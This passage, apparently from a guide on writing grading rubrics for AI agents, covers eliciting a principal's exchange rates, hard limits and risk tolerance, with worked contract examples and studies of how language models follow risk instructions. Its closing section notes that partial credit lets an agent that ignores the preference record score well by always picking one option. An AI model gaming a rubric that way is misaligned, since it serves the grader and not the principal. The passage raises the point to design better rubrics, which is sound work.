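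Showing people the ranges does not fully correct the error. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes an experiment in which people weighed salary against holiday in a job. When the range of holiday doubled, from 10–20 days to 5–25, people who assigned weights directly gave holiday no more weight than before. The experiment comes from Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, who compared three ways of asking for weights. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports the results on a scale where 0 means people ignored the range and 1 means they adjusted fully. Direct importance ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*,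 also found too little adjustment with both methods they tested.

Even careful swing weighting therefore leaves some error, and the simplest protection is to record the rate itself, $15,000 a week, and recalculate the weights from it whenever the ranges change. Monat instead proposes fixing each scale in advance, based on what the decision-maker has experienced or can imagine. In one example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 when choosing among three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100. If the cheapest scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins, even though it is worst or tied for worst on everything else. On a scale covering all the prices the buyer might consider, a $200 difference would barely affect the scores.

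Fixed scales suit a rubric that covers many decisions, because the weights can stay the same across cases. Monat would pair them with ordinary importance weights, arguing that people are reluctant to change these. That works only if the principal has the fixed range in mind when naming a weight, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than others. Fixing the range first and then asking the swing question about it is safer.

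Consistency checks also help. Baron asked 58 people to compare health conditions in sets of three, where any two answers imply the third. If one condition is half as bad as a second, and the second is half as bad as a third, the first must be a quarter as bad as the third. When people rated the conditions directly, their first answers were typically out by a factor of about 2.2. This fell to 1.6 when they saw the three questions together and answered again, and to 1.4 when they also saw a consistent set of numbers that they were free to ignore, though some may have just copied those numbers. A rubric author who wants the principal's own view should point out the conflict and let the principal choose which answer to change.

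### Hard limits

Principals have some requirements that no gain on other objectives can make up for. Suppose this principal will not buy from a supplier without a safety certificate. The certificate has to be a hard limit that removes uncertified bids before scoring, because a bid can make up for even a heavy safety weight with its other scores. With a weight of 0.4 on safety, an uncertified bid that is best on price and delay scores 0.6 and beats a certified bid that is worst on both.

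Removing bids can change the weights. If the only bid with an eight-week delay is removed because it has no certificate, the longest remaining delay may be four weeks, which would return the weights to 0.625 and 0.375. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) has analysts discard any option that misses a minimum standard before they assign weights.

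The principal can also trade off safety against other objectives above the limit, if they would give up something for a better rating than the certificate requires. Its weight may still be small. The same guidance gives the example of a family who care a great deal about safety but find that all the cars on their list are about equally safe. Safety should then get a low weight, because it hardly distinguishes the cars.

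People also call things essential when they would give them up in exchange for enough of something else. If a principal insists on delivery within four weeks, the rubric writer can ask whether they would accept a bid that is one day later and $50,000 cheaper. If they would, the deadline is a strong preference and belongs in the rubric's weights. A rubric that treated it as a hard limit would make the agent spend an extra $50,000 to get delivery one day sooner.

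### When the principal cannot or will not name a price

Goodwin and Wright's owner could compare the benefits of the offices with one another but not with money. The analysis therefore scored the benefits from 0 to 100 and set the annual cost beside them. Three offices cost more than Gorton Square and offered less, so the owner could reject them without pricing anything. A fourth saved only $200 compared with Addison Square and was 16 points worse. That left three:

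| Office | Benefits | Annual cost | Best if a point of benefit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlisle Walk | 47.4 | $6,700 | less than $414 |
| Gorton Square | 60.2 | $12,000 | $414 to $1,117 |
| Addison Square | 80.8 | $35,000 | more than $1,117 |

Each boundary is the extra cost of the next office divided by its extra benefit. The owner now only had to decide which of three bands contained the dollar value of a point of benefit, which is much easier than naming the exact value. One comparison was enough to decide this. The owner would pay $15,000 a year to go from the worst image to the best, and image carried 23 of the 100 points, so a point was worth about $652. At that value, Gorton Square was the best choice.

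Some principals will refuse to state even a rough exchange rate, for instance when one of the objectives is the safety of their staff or the survival of an old building. A grader can still fail an agent that picked an option worse than another on every objective, since that choice is wrong at any exchange rate. For choices among the remaining options, the rubric could credit the agent for returning the decision to the principal and showing the exchange rates at which the best option changes. The rubric's author should not give the objective a weight of zero, because the agent would then sacrifice it for any gain on another objective, however small. The author also should not treat the objective as a hard limit unless the principal says it is one, because a principal who won't state a rate may still accept some loss on that objective.

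### Preferences that form during the questions

Many principals don't think about what a week of delay is worth until someone asks. Goodwin and Wright's owner first put the midpoint of the floor areas at 1,000 square feet, then rejected two other figures before settling on 700. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them, so the form of the question affects the answer.

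They measured the effect in an experiment that asked 336 people to weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops when choosing an apartment. The middle objective received an average weight of 0.272 when people compared each objective with the one they considered most important, and 0.331 when they compared each with the least important one. Combining the two sets of answers gave 0.299. Nobody knows these people's true weights, if they had any, so the combined figure is not necessarily right, but it depends less on which question the analyst asked.

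Exchange rates can also shift with the size of the purchase. Baron asked 53 people how they would trade travel time against savings on a CD player and on a television that cost three times as much. They valued an hour nearly twice as highly when buying the television. A rubric author should therefore ask the principal about delay on a contract of the size the agent will handle, rather than reuse a rate from smaller purchases.

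Because the answers change with how the question is asked, a rubric author should ask it in at least two ways, show the principal which option each answer would favour, and let them revise. If the result surprises the principal, the list may lack an objective, or two objectives may interact. The author should then record the range of answers that remains after revision, along with the questions that produced it.

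A range is often precise enough. Goodwin and Wright's owner gave 81% of the weight to objectives that would bring in business, and Addison Square would offer the most benefits of any office until that share fell to about 52%. In the supplier example, the late $200,000 bid beats the punctual $280,000 bid as long as a week of delay costs the principal less than $20,000. If the principal puts that cost between $12,000 and $18,000, the grader can fail an agent that chose the punctual bid. If the principal puts it between $15,000 and $25,000, the grader has no basis for failing either choice until the principal has thought further.

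## Measuring the principal's risk attitude

To rank gambles, the rubric author needs the principal's risk attitude as well as the weights and exchange rates from the last section. Few people can state their risk attitude as a number, so the author has to infer it from something easier to supply, such as answers about simple gambles, past decisions, a rating on a scale or a written statement.

### Questions about gambles

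The most direct method is to ask the principal for certainty equivalents. McNamee and Celona start by giving two sums arbitrary utilities, such as 0 for $0 and 1 for $10,000. They then offer a 70% chance of the $10,000 and ask what sure sum would be exactly as good. If the principal says $5,000, that sum has the same utility as the gamble, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This gives a third point on the utility curve, and each further gamble adds another. An analyst who assumes the exponential form needs only one answer, which here gives a risk tolerance R of about $5,900.

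The first few points may not lie on a smooth curve, because people aren't used to naming certainty equivalents. Even small negative numbers also alarm people, which can put a kink in the curve at zero. McNamee and Celona suggest adding a sure sum to every outcome and asking again, which moves the zero without changing the problem.

A quicker method is to ask the principal for the largest sum X at which they would still accept an even chance of winning X or losing half of X. That sum is roughly R, or 0.96 times R for an exponential utility function. In a second version, the principal has three chances in four of winning X and one in four of losing X, and the largest acceptable X is 1.10 times R. The owner with an R of $500,000 would accept the first bet up to a win of $481,000 and a loss of $241,000, and the second up to a win or loss of $549,000. If the two answers imply very different values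 of R, the principal probably needs more time with the questions. The president of Positronics, the company in McNamee and Celona's running example, tried all these methods and got values that varied considerably, partly because he had never worked with explicit probabilities.

With a price list, a person makes a series of choices between two options instead of answering an open question. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a well-known price list by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Each option has a 10% chance of its better payoff in the first row, and that chance rises by 10 percentage points with each row. A risk-neutral person picks A in the first four rows and B after that, while a cautious person switches to B later. In Holt and Laury's experiments, 56% to 81% of people were cautious by this measure.

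A rubric author could build a similar list from the three contracts, with option B set against sure sums of 200, 150, 100, 50 and 0. A principal who prefers a sure 100 to option B, but prefers option B to a sure 50, has an R between about 395 and 515. Long lists are tiring, and people may tend to switch near the middle of whatever range they see. Letting them mark the switching point on a slider makes the task easier.

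Clatterbuck and colleagues also quote a question from a German survey that needs only one answer. It asks people how much of a €100,000 prize they would put into an investment that is equally likely to double or halve in value in two years. The bet has the same form as the even chance of winning X or losing half of X, but here people name the amount they like best, not the largest they would tolerate. For an exponential utility function, the best amount is 0.46 times R, so someone who invests €40,000 has an R of about €87,000. An author who mistook that amount for the largest tolerable one would estimate the principal's R at about half its actual value.

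All of these questions, like those about exchange rates, should use sums of the size the agent will handle. Someone who values a coin toss for $200 at $60, about as much as the bolder executives in McNamee and Celona's seminars bid, has an R of about $111. Someone who first picks option B in the seventh row of Holt and Laury's list has an R between $1.90 and $3.40 and would therefore sell an even chance of $100 for about $2, which hardly anyone would do.

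People are often more cautious about small gambles than any utility function of wealth can explain, given that they accept large gambles on good enough terms. Their answers to the same question also vary randomly. *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* proposes that both happen because people judge gambles from imprecise mental impressions of the sums involved. If so, some of the caution a principal shows about a small test gamble is misjudgement, and a rubric should not carry it over to a contract worth $900,000.

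### Past choices, ratings and written statements

The advantage of using past decisions is that the principal really made them. An owner who took option C when A and B were also on offer must have an R between about 131 and 1,425, and further decisions would narrow that range. But records often leave out the options the principal turned down, and a refusal can have causes other than caution. Managers at Positronics had been discarding ventures they thought too risky for the president, but when analysts measured his attitude, they found he was willing to take much larger risks. He had often rejected ventures because he thought their promoters overstated the chance of success. An analyst who inferred R from those refusals, using the promoters' probabilities, would have judged him far more cautious than he was.

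The quickest method is to ask people to rate their willingness to take risks, usually from 0 to 10. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose sorting users into five classes by their rating and giving each class an agent that behaves accordingly. An airport assistant might tell users who answer 0 or 1 to arrive six hours before an international flight, and those who answer 9 or 10 to arrive one hour before.

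Somebody has to decide which behaviour each rating stands for. *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball* (Kimball 2020), a blog post about a joint paper, explains that financial advisers' scales typically measure where a person ranks in the population, but the theory needs the numerical value of their risk parameter. A client who answers 7 may be bolder than most people, but nobody can calculate from the 7 whether they should take option B.

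People usually give an AI agent their wishes in writing, and a phrase such as "be careful with my money" leaves R almost as uncertain as a rating does. Stating a price for a gamble is more exact. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports making models risk-neutral by telling them they would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. A cautious version might set the price at $3.

Models follow such statements readily, even where they shouldn't. *Engineering Simplicity* tests models in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best in these auctions by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever their attitude to risk. Without instructions, the models underbid by 2.67 on average. Instructions to be risk-averse increased this to 4.71, and instructions to seek risk led Claude to overbid by 8.40. A written risk attitude should therefore specify which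 decisions it covers.

### Showing an agent choices or giving it instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their attitude to risk better through choices or through instructions. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants could refer to those choices while writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would check the agent against these answers. The agent's choices could decide a cash bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

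For each participant, the researchers set up one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with the 13 earlier choices and another with the written instructions. They counted how many of the 13 new choices each copy predicted correctly, and compared these results with several alternatives:

| What the prediction was based on | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two past choices from easy pairs | 68% |
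| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 past choices | 73% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |
| A utility function fitted to the 13 past choices | 75% |

The gap between choices and instructions was statistically clear but small, at less than half a lottery per person. Even an agent that knew nothing about the person got more than eight of the 13 right. Two pairs in each set were easy, for example because one lottery was better in every respect, and both copies predicted nearly all of those. On the five hard pairs, the copy based on past choices matched 69% of the person's new choices, and the copy based on instructions matched 66%. Some of the remaining mismatches may be unavoidable, since people don't always choose consistently.

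Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from hard pairs or from pairs designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. Choices from easy pairs were less useful because people with very different attitudes make the same ones. A rubric author who has little time with the principal should therefore ask about gambles near the point where the principal would change their mind. For an owner thought to have an R of around 500, a choice between option B and a sure 100 is more informative than a choice between option B and a sure 300.

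The problem with people's written instructions seems to be how they are written, since Claude's versions predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. Claude's were more than six times as long and used words such as "expected" and "value" much more often. This suggests having a model draft the statement from the principal's choices and then having the principal correct it. But the choice of model matters. Instructions written by GPT-5.4 were no better than people's own, although GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's.

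The better source also varied from person to person. Choices predicted better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When Ellis and Huang had participants pick one source for the agent, only 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A rubric author therefore shouldn't rely on the principal's opinion about which source is better, but can hold back a few of the principal's choices and test which source predicts them better.

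A rubric may well contain both a written statement of the principal's risk attitude and a list of past choices, and the two will sometimes conflict. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent given both sources followed the written instructions in 67% of conflicts when it ran on Claude and in 49% when it ran on GPT-5.4. If the rubric does not specify which source takes priority, the result will depend on the grading model.

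### When the rating changes

Ellis and Huang collected all their data in one sitting. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US panel survey that asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 which of four levels of financial risk they were willing to take. Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different level the second time, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. The financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds, although the average answer barely moved. In a Swiss and German study with no crisis in between, about a third of people changed their answer by two points or more on a 0–10 scale after six months.

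Bakshi and colleagues then asked seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, what share of their savings 800 of these households should hold in stocks. Each model saw every household twice, once with its 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 risk answer, with all other facts identical. The advised share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating the question with the same risk answer moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Two graders using the same client's ratings from different years could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same portfolio.

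One response is to give an unreliable answer less weight. Classical test theory, a branch of statistics that deals with imperfect measurements, treats each answer as the person's true attitude plus random noise. The best estimate of the attitude starts from the answer that the person's age, income and other facts would predict, then moves only part of the way towards the answer they gave:

estimate = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − q) / (1 − q)

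Here x is the client's answer, m is the answer predicted from the facts, ρ is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions, and q is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict. In the US panel, ρ was 0.47 and q was 0.21, so λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33. If the facts predict a 2 on the four-level scale and the client answers 3, the estimate is 2.33.

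The models made almost no such allowance. Five of them responded to the answer as strongly as when Bakshi and colleagues told them it was very reliable, and the two Claude models responded somewhat less strongly. If each model had applied the discount to its own way of turning attitudes into advice, the swings would have shrunk by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. That figure assumes that every change of answer is noise and that the models' response to "very reliable" reflects their real view of how attitude should affect advice. If the answers were more reliable than the panel suggests, with a ρ of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would hardly be overreacting, and the other six would swing 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should.

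Applying the discount to a rubric would remove two thirds of the difference between what the principal said and what similar people say. This would correct the answer of a principal who misread the question, but if the principal really is unusually cautious, it would move the rubric toward other people's attitude. The facts used for the prediction, such as age and income, mainly relate to a person's capacity for risk, not their willingness to take it.

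Warning the models about unreliable answers had a similar effect. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that about four in ten people choose a different statement two years later. The note cut the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models, but it also moved all clients towards a middling portfolio. The average stock allocation for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk rose from 4% to 22%.

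Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better than the warning note. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, today's answer was one level away from the previous one. A model that advised at once moved its recommendation by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the difference and the client replied that they had picked the wrong statement, the recommendation moved only 1.9 points from what it would have been without the mistake. When the client replied that the change was deliberate, the models responded in full, whereas the warning note had halved their response to real changes too. Real conversations will probably go less smoothly, because the replies in this test were unambiguous and the researchers supplied the question. It still makes sense for a rubric author to keep the principal's earlier answers and ask about any change before rewriting the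 rubric.

Asking more questions should also help. In theory, averaging three equally good risk questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, would give a reliability of 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues added three questions about specific investments, which for most models made the advice more cautious but no steadier relative to the differences between clients. Because those questions were about particular products, the result is only weak evidence about how well a well-designed set of questions on the same attitude would work.

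### Which evidence to trust

Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the evidence on these methods in 2024. They concluded that people's actual behaviour is a more valid guide to their risk attitude than their hypothetical choices, and that general self-ratings and track records are more reliable than choices among lotteries. One reason was that Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious when the money was real and became more so as the stakes rose, while those choosing hypothetically did not. Another was that different lottery methods give conflicting results about which of two people is more cautious. By contrast, in a survey of about 22,000 Germans, a rating of general willingness to take risks was fairly reliable and predicted behaviour in paid experiments. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the 0–10 rating and adjusting it in each area of life as the agent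 learns more.

Ellis and Huang's results seem to contradict this, since lottery choices predicted better than people's own descriptions. But their lotteries paid real money, and they tested predictions on more lotteries of the same kind, within the same half hour. Clatterbuck and colleagues were mainly worried about using lottery answers to predict behaviour elsewhere. Ellis and Huang also compared choices with free-form instructions and never gave an agent a 0–10 rating.

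Bakshi and colleagues' figures challenge the recommended starting point more directly. Single ratings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.57 with the same person's later answer. Ratings may well be steadier than lottery choices, as earlier reviews have found, but a single rating may still be too unsteady to determine how an agent handles somebody's savings.

For a rubric that grades one kind of decision, the principal's past decisions of that kind are probably the best evidence, as long as the author knows which options and odds the principal had in mind. If there are too few, the author can ask the principal to choose among realistic options at realistic stakes. A general rating of willingness to take risks is useful mainly as a check, because attitudes differ between areas of life. In the German survey, people's ratings for areas such as driving, health and money correlated at only about 0.5.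 If an owner rates their own willingness at 9 but prefers a sure 100 to option B, the author should point out the mismatch before writing anything down.

### Principals who do not maximise expected utility

Every method that produces an R assumes that the principal ranks gambles by average utility. The French economist Maurice Allais challenged this in 1953 with two pairs of gambles, which Clatterbuck and colleagues present as follows:

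| Gamble | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. No utility function fits both preferences. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, and call the utility of $5 million u. Gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than gamble 2 only if 1 > 0.89 + 0.10u, so u must be below 1.1. Gamble 4 has a higher expected utility than gamble 3 only if 0.10u > 0.11, so u must be above 1.1.

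This pattern and similar ones are common. Ellis and Huang gave each person four opportunities to show an Allais-type pattern or its reverse, and 75% did so at least once. Each additional instance lowered the accuracy of predictions based on the person's written instructions by about 4 points, and of predictions based on their choices by about 2.6 points. Ellis and Huang suggest that such attitudes are harder to put into words because the person would have to explain how they weigh probabilities as well as how they value money.

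Buchak's risk-weighted rule can account for the pattern. When a gamble has more than two outcomes, the rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility up to the next outcome, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least as well as that next outcome. With r(p) = p², gamble 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² × (u − 1), gamble 3 is worth 0.11², and gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × u. Both popular preferences hold for any u between 1.21 and 2.99.

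The same r(p) earlier made option B worth 75 and C worth 210 to someone who values every dollar equally, against a sure 200 for A. Such a principal is cautious although their utility function is a straight line. Like the owner with an R of 500, they choose C. The two principals agree on these contracts, but they part ways if all the payoffs are ten times smaller or larger:

| Size of payoffs | Values of A, B, C at R = 500 | Values of A, B, C with squared chances |
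|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 20, **32**, 25 | 20, 7.5, **21** |
| As stated | 200, 94, **239** | 200, 75, **210** |
| Ten times | **2,000**, −1,653, 1,291 | 2,000, 750, **2,100** |

The owner with an R of 500 takes risks freely with small sums and is cautious with very large ones, while the other principal is equally cautious at every scale. A rubric author can therefore tell which description fits a principal by repeating the question at a tenth of the stakes. The choice of description also matters when using answers about small gambles to predict large decisions. The person who valued a $200 coin toss at $60 either has an R of about $111 or values money linearly and gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.30. An R of $111 implies that they would pay almost $200,000 to avoid option B. The 0.30 weight makes option B worth $130,000 to them, which is much easier to believe.

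Not every rubric needs a risk function. Ellis and Huang's fitted utility function matched 75% of new choices, which was as good as anything else they tried, and a more complicated model that allows for Allais-type choices did about equally well. Clatterbuck and colleagues find no consensus on which theory describes people best, and suspect that one person may follow different theories at different times. R is a reasonable summary for a principal whose decisions all involve similar sums. If the principal faces both small and very large gambles, the rubric's author should check the answers at both ends of the range.

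### Observed and considered preferences

McNamee and Celona treat the rules of expected utility as a description of how people would wish to decide, so they would not be troubled to learn that people break those rules. On their view, someone who notices an inconsistency in their own choices has a reason to revise them. For the rubric author, the question is whether this principal agrees.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, developed a procedure that collects a person's choices among gambles, shows them which choices conflict with rules of rational choice, and lets them reconsider. In a test with 596 Cornell students choosing hypothetical retirement investments, the revised choices were on average more consistent with almost all of the rules. The students may have been correcting mistakes, but some may have taken the question as a hint that their first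 answer was wrong. A fair version would also present keeping both choices as a reasonable option.

Considered preferences are a better basis for a rubric than observed choices when the stakes are large, when the principal has had no practice because the choice is rare, or when an observed choice was plainly a mistake, such as picking a lottery that is worse in every respect. They are also better when the agent is meant to improve on the principal's habits. Someone who has kept all their savings in cash for years out of inertia may not want an agent to do the same, but a rubric fitted to their past choices would reward it for doing so. Observed choices are good enough for frequent, minor decisions where the principal wants the agent to act as they would, such as how early to leave for the airport. They may also be the only evidence available if nobody can reach the principal.

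Sometimes the principal looks at the conflict and stands by both choices. For example, a person may prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because they would never forgive themselves for ending up with nothing, and still prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3. A rubric author who forces an R on this person is recording the author's own theory. The rubric should instead contain a risk function, or the principal's choices with their reasons. The author should not infer deeper preferences that the principal has never expressed. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a developer who overrides both what users say and what they do is imposing its own standards, and a rubric that does this should attribute those standards to the developer.

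## Turning the stated preferences into rubric items

The rubric author now has the principal's objectives, the rates at which the principal would trade one for another, and a measure of how much risk the principal accepts. Before writing items, the author should put these into a short preference record that both the agent and the grader can read, so that the items can refer to the record without repeating it.

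### The preference record

Suppose the owner choosing among the three contracts also buys supplies, and feels the same way about late delivery and safety certificates as the buyer in the supplier example. With all sums in thousands of dollars, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Objectives and ranges | Profit on a contract, from −200 to 900. Price of a supply order, from 200 to 300. Delay on an order, from 0 to 4 weeks |
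| Exchange rate | One week of delay is as bad as paying 15 more |
| Hard limits | No contract that could lose more than the reserve of 400. No supplier without a safety certificate |
| Risk attitude | R = 500, from answers that put it between 395 and 515 |
| Sample choices | Contract C over a sure 200; a sure 100 over contract B; contract B over a sure 50 |
| Close calls | Options count as equal if their certainty equivalents differ by less than 10 |
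| Serious mistakes | Choosing an option worth 100 less than the best one earns no credit |
| Not covered | Effects on staff and on the firm's reputation |
| Source and date | Interview with the owner, who approved the record on 1 March. It lapses on 1 September, or earlier if the reserve falls below 400 or the company changes hands |

The agent can apply the exchange rate and R together by first converting everything to money. For example, a bid of 220 with an even chance of delivery four weeks late costs the owner either 220 or 280. At R = 500, that is as bad as a certain cost of 250.9, so the bid beats a punctual one at 265. The risk adds less than 1 to the average cost of 250 because the sums at stake are small compared with R. An agent that ignored R would therefore still buy supplies well, but it would choose the wrong contract.

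A word such as "cautious" is too vague to replace the number. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to be risk-averse, using lists of first-person statements that described the attitude. They noted that "risk-averse" alone could mean almost anything, so they included a number in every list, equivalent to an R of $100. Some lists also had worked examples, half ending in the safe option (a sure $40 instead of a coin toss for $100) and half in the gamble (a 75% chance of $600 instead of a sure $5). The owner's sample choices have the same balance, which makes it harder to mistake the attitude for a plain liking for certainty. The samples should be few, because adding examples usually made the trained models less likely to choose as an R of $100 implies.

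The grader should use the version of the record that the agent saw. If the owner's R changes between the decision and the grading, the new value applies only to later decisions.

### Preferences the agent could not see

A rubric should not penalize an agent for missing preferences that it could neither see nor ask about. Like grading by results, such a penalty favors agents that happened to guess right. In training, it also teaches the agent to assume that every principal wants what most of them want.

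Models also have default risk attitudes. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) compares three model families on investment questions. Llama leaned towards low risk, Gemini was moderately bold and very consistent, and GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. All three changed their answers, by different amounts, when the prompt assigned them an age, a level of wealth or an attitude to risk. Without a record of the principal's preferences, the agent's choice will depend partly on which company built it.

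Some benchmarks hide the preferences on purpose. *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI adviser can rank stocks for an investor after reading an interview and a log of the investor's earlier decisions, without seeing the risk parameters behind the answer key. This is a reasonable test of inference. But the researchers fitted those parameters to all of each investor's choices, including those made after the ranking under test, so an adviser could interpret all its evidence correctly and still lose marks.

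Their interview is a good model for a preference record. It was based on a questionnaire about investors' finances, experience and attitude to risk, which followed the European and American rules on whether an investment suits a client. To test how well an agent serves a principal, an evaluator could give the agent the interview answers directly. If the evaluator also wants to test whether the agent asks good questions, the agent needs someone to ask, and the rubric should give credit for the questions.

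### Five kinds of item

A values criterion such as "the choice reflects the principal's values" combines several checks that a grader can make separately. The table gives a poor and a better wording for each.

| Check | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the aims | "Understands the principal's needs" | "Correctly states the objectives, limits and risk attitude in the record that bear on this decision" |
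| Hard limits | "Takes the principal's limits into account" | "The chosen option breaks no hard limit in the record" |
| The choice | "Chooses a prudent option" | "Under the record, the chosen option is worth as much as the best one available; credit falls as the shortfall grows" |
| The tradeoff | "Weighs risks and benefits carefully" | "States what the principal gains and gives up by taking this option instead of its closest rivals, in the record's units" |
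| Asking | "Asks for clarification where appropriate" | "Asks, or returns the decision, if the record lacks something that could change the best option; otherwise decides" |

The item on restating the aims helps the evaluator see why a choice was wrong. An agent that reads R as 2,000 and picks option B has misread R but calculated correctly. If it states R as 500 and still picks B, the error is in its arithmetic or its judgement. The item requires the agent to restate only the entries that matter to the decision, because otherwise it could earn the points by copying out the whole record.

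Under the poor wording for hard limits, an agent can pass by discussing the reserve of 400 thoughtfully, even if it then signs a contract that could lose 600. Under the better wording, the grade depends only on the option the agent chose.

"Prudent" is a poor word for the choice because it favours caution whatever the record contains. It would suit the owner with an R of 100 but mislead a grader working for the owner with an R of 2,000. Testing whether graders agree will not reveal the problem, because they might all call option A prudent. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) makes the general point that rubrics can produce reliable scores and still fail to measure what they should.

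An agent can satisfy the poor wording of the tradeoff item with phrases that fit any decision, such as "this option balances risk and return". The better wording requires figures from the case. The item should also describe what earns partial credit, because model graders tend to score partial answers too high. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a model grader with psychologists on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, and the most common disagreement was that the psychologists gave 1 and the model gave 2.

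Under the poor wording for asking, an agent that asks about everything gets full marks. The better wording also deducts credit for needless questions. Close calls need separate treatment. If the record implies that two options are worth nearly the same to the owner, picking the wrong one does little harm by that measure, but something outside the record, such as the firm's reputation, could easily change which is better. A fair rule is to give full credit either for asking or for choosing one and reporting how close they were.

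### The rubric for the three contracts

The following rubric covers the owner's choice among options A, B and C at R = 500, on a scale of 20 points.

| Item | Points | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Pass or fail | The chosen contract cannot lose more than 400. A, B and C all pass | None | A contract that could lose more than 400 fails the whole decision |
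| Aims | 3 | States that the owner wants profit, has an R of 500 and can lose at most 400 | 1 point if one of these is missing | Any of these is wrong |
| Choice | 10 | C | 6.1 points for A | B |
| Tradeoff | 4 | Compares the chosen contract with both others, using their payoffs and chances | 2 points for comparing it with only one | General remarks without figures |
| Asking | 3 | Decides, since the record settles the matter | 1 point for deciding but also asking for something already in the record | Returns the decision to the owner |

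An agent that picks C could earn the tradeoff points by explaining that C averages 100 less than B but avoids B's 50% chance of losing 200, and that choosing C over A means giving up a sure 200 for an 80% chance of 300 and a 20% chance of 50.

The 6.1 points for option A come from its loss in certainty equivalent, which is the difference between what the best option is worth to the owner and what the chosen one is worth. The credit is

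credit = max(0, 1 − loss / L)

where L is the loss at which credit reaches zero. The record sets L at 100. Option C is worth 239 to this owner and option A is worth 200, so choosing A loses 39 and earns 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 of the ten points. Option B is worth 94, so choosing it loses 145 and earns nothing.

Certainty equivalents suit this purpose better than utilities because they are sums of money. At R = 500 the average utilities of A, B and C are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.38. An owner can't tell from those figures whether the gap of 0.05 between A and C is serious, but can easily judge the same gap when it is expressed as a loss of $39,000.

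L depends on what the principal cares about, so the author should ask the principal for it. If L were 200, A would earn 0.81 and B would earn 0.28. An author could avoid asking by dividing each loss by the gap between the best and worst options on the list, which would give A a credit of 0.73. But then adding a fourth contract worth −500 would raise A's credit to 0.95, although A had not changed.

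Uncertainty about R matters much less in this case. The owner's answers put R between 395 and 515, and across that range C is best, A earns between 0.61 and 0.64, and B earns nothing. If the record only put R between 200 and 1,000, C would still be best, but B's credit could be anything from 0 to 0.61. The rubric's author would then have to ask the owner more questions, or give credit only for C and treat A and B as wrong by an unknown amount.

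An agent that chose B and did everything else perfectly would still earn 10 of the 20 points, so the author also needs to be careful about how the items add up.

### One template for many principals

Apart from the points for particular contracts, nothing in the better wordings depends on this owner. To grade an agent working for someone else, the author changes the record and leaves the items alone. The credit for each choice then follows from the new R, here with L still at 100:

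| Choice | Credit at R = 100 | Credit at R = 500 | Credit at R = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.00** | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | **1.00** |
| C | 0.83 | **1.00** | 0.72 |

The template also works for principals who do not maximise expected utility. For the person who values every dollar equally but squares the chances, contracts A, B and C are worth 200, 75 and 210, so C earns full credit, A earns 0.90 and B earns nothing. The record would contain the risk function instead of R.

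The table also shows a weakness of partial credit. An agent that ignored the record and always chose C would average 0.85 across the three principals, compared with 0.33 if only the best choice counted. In training, an agent might well learn to choose C for every principal, as it would if it could not see the record.

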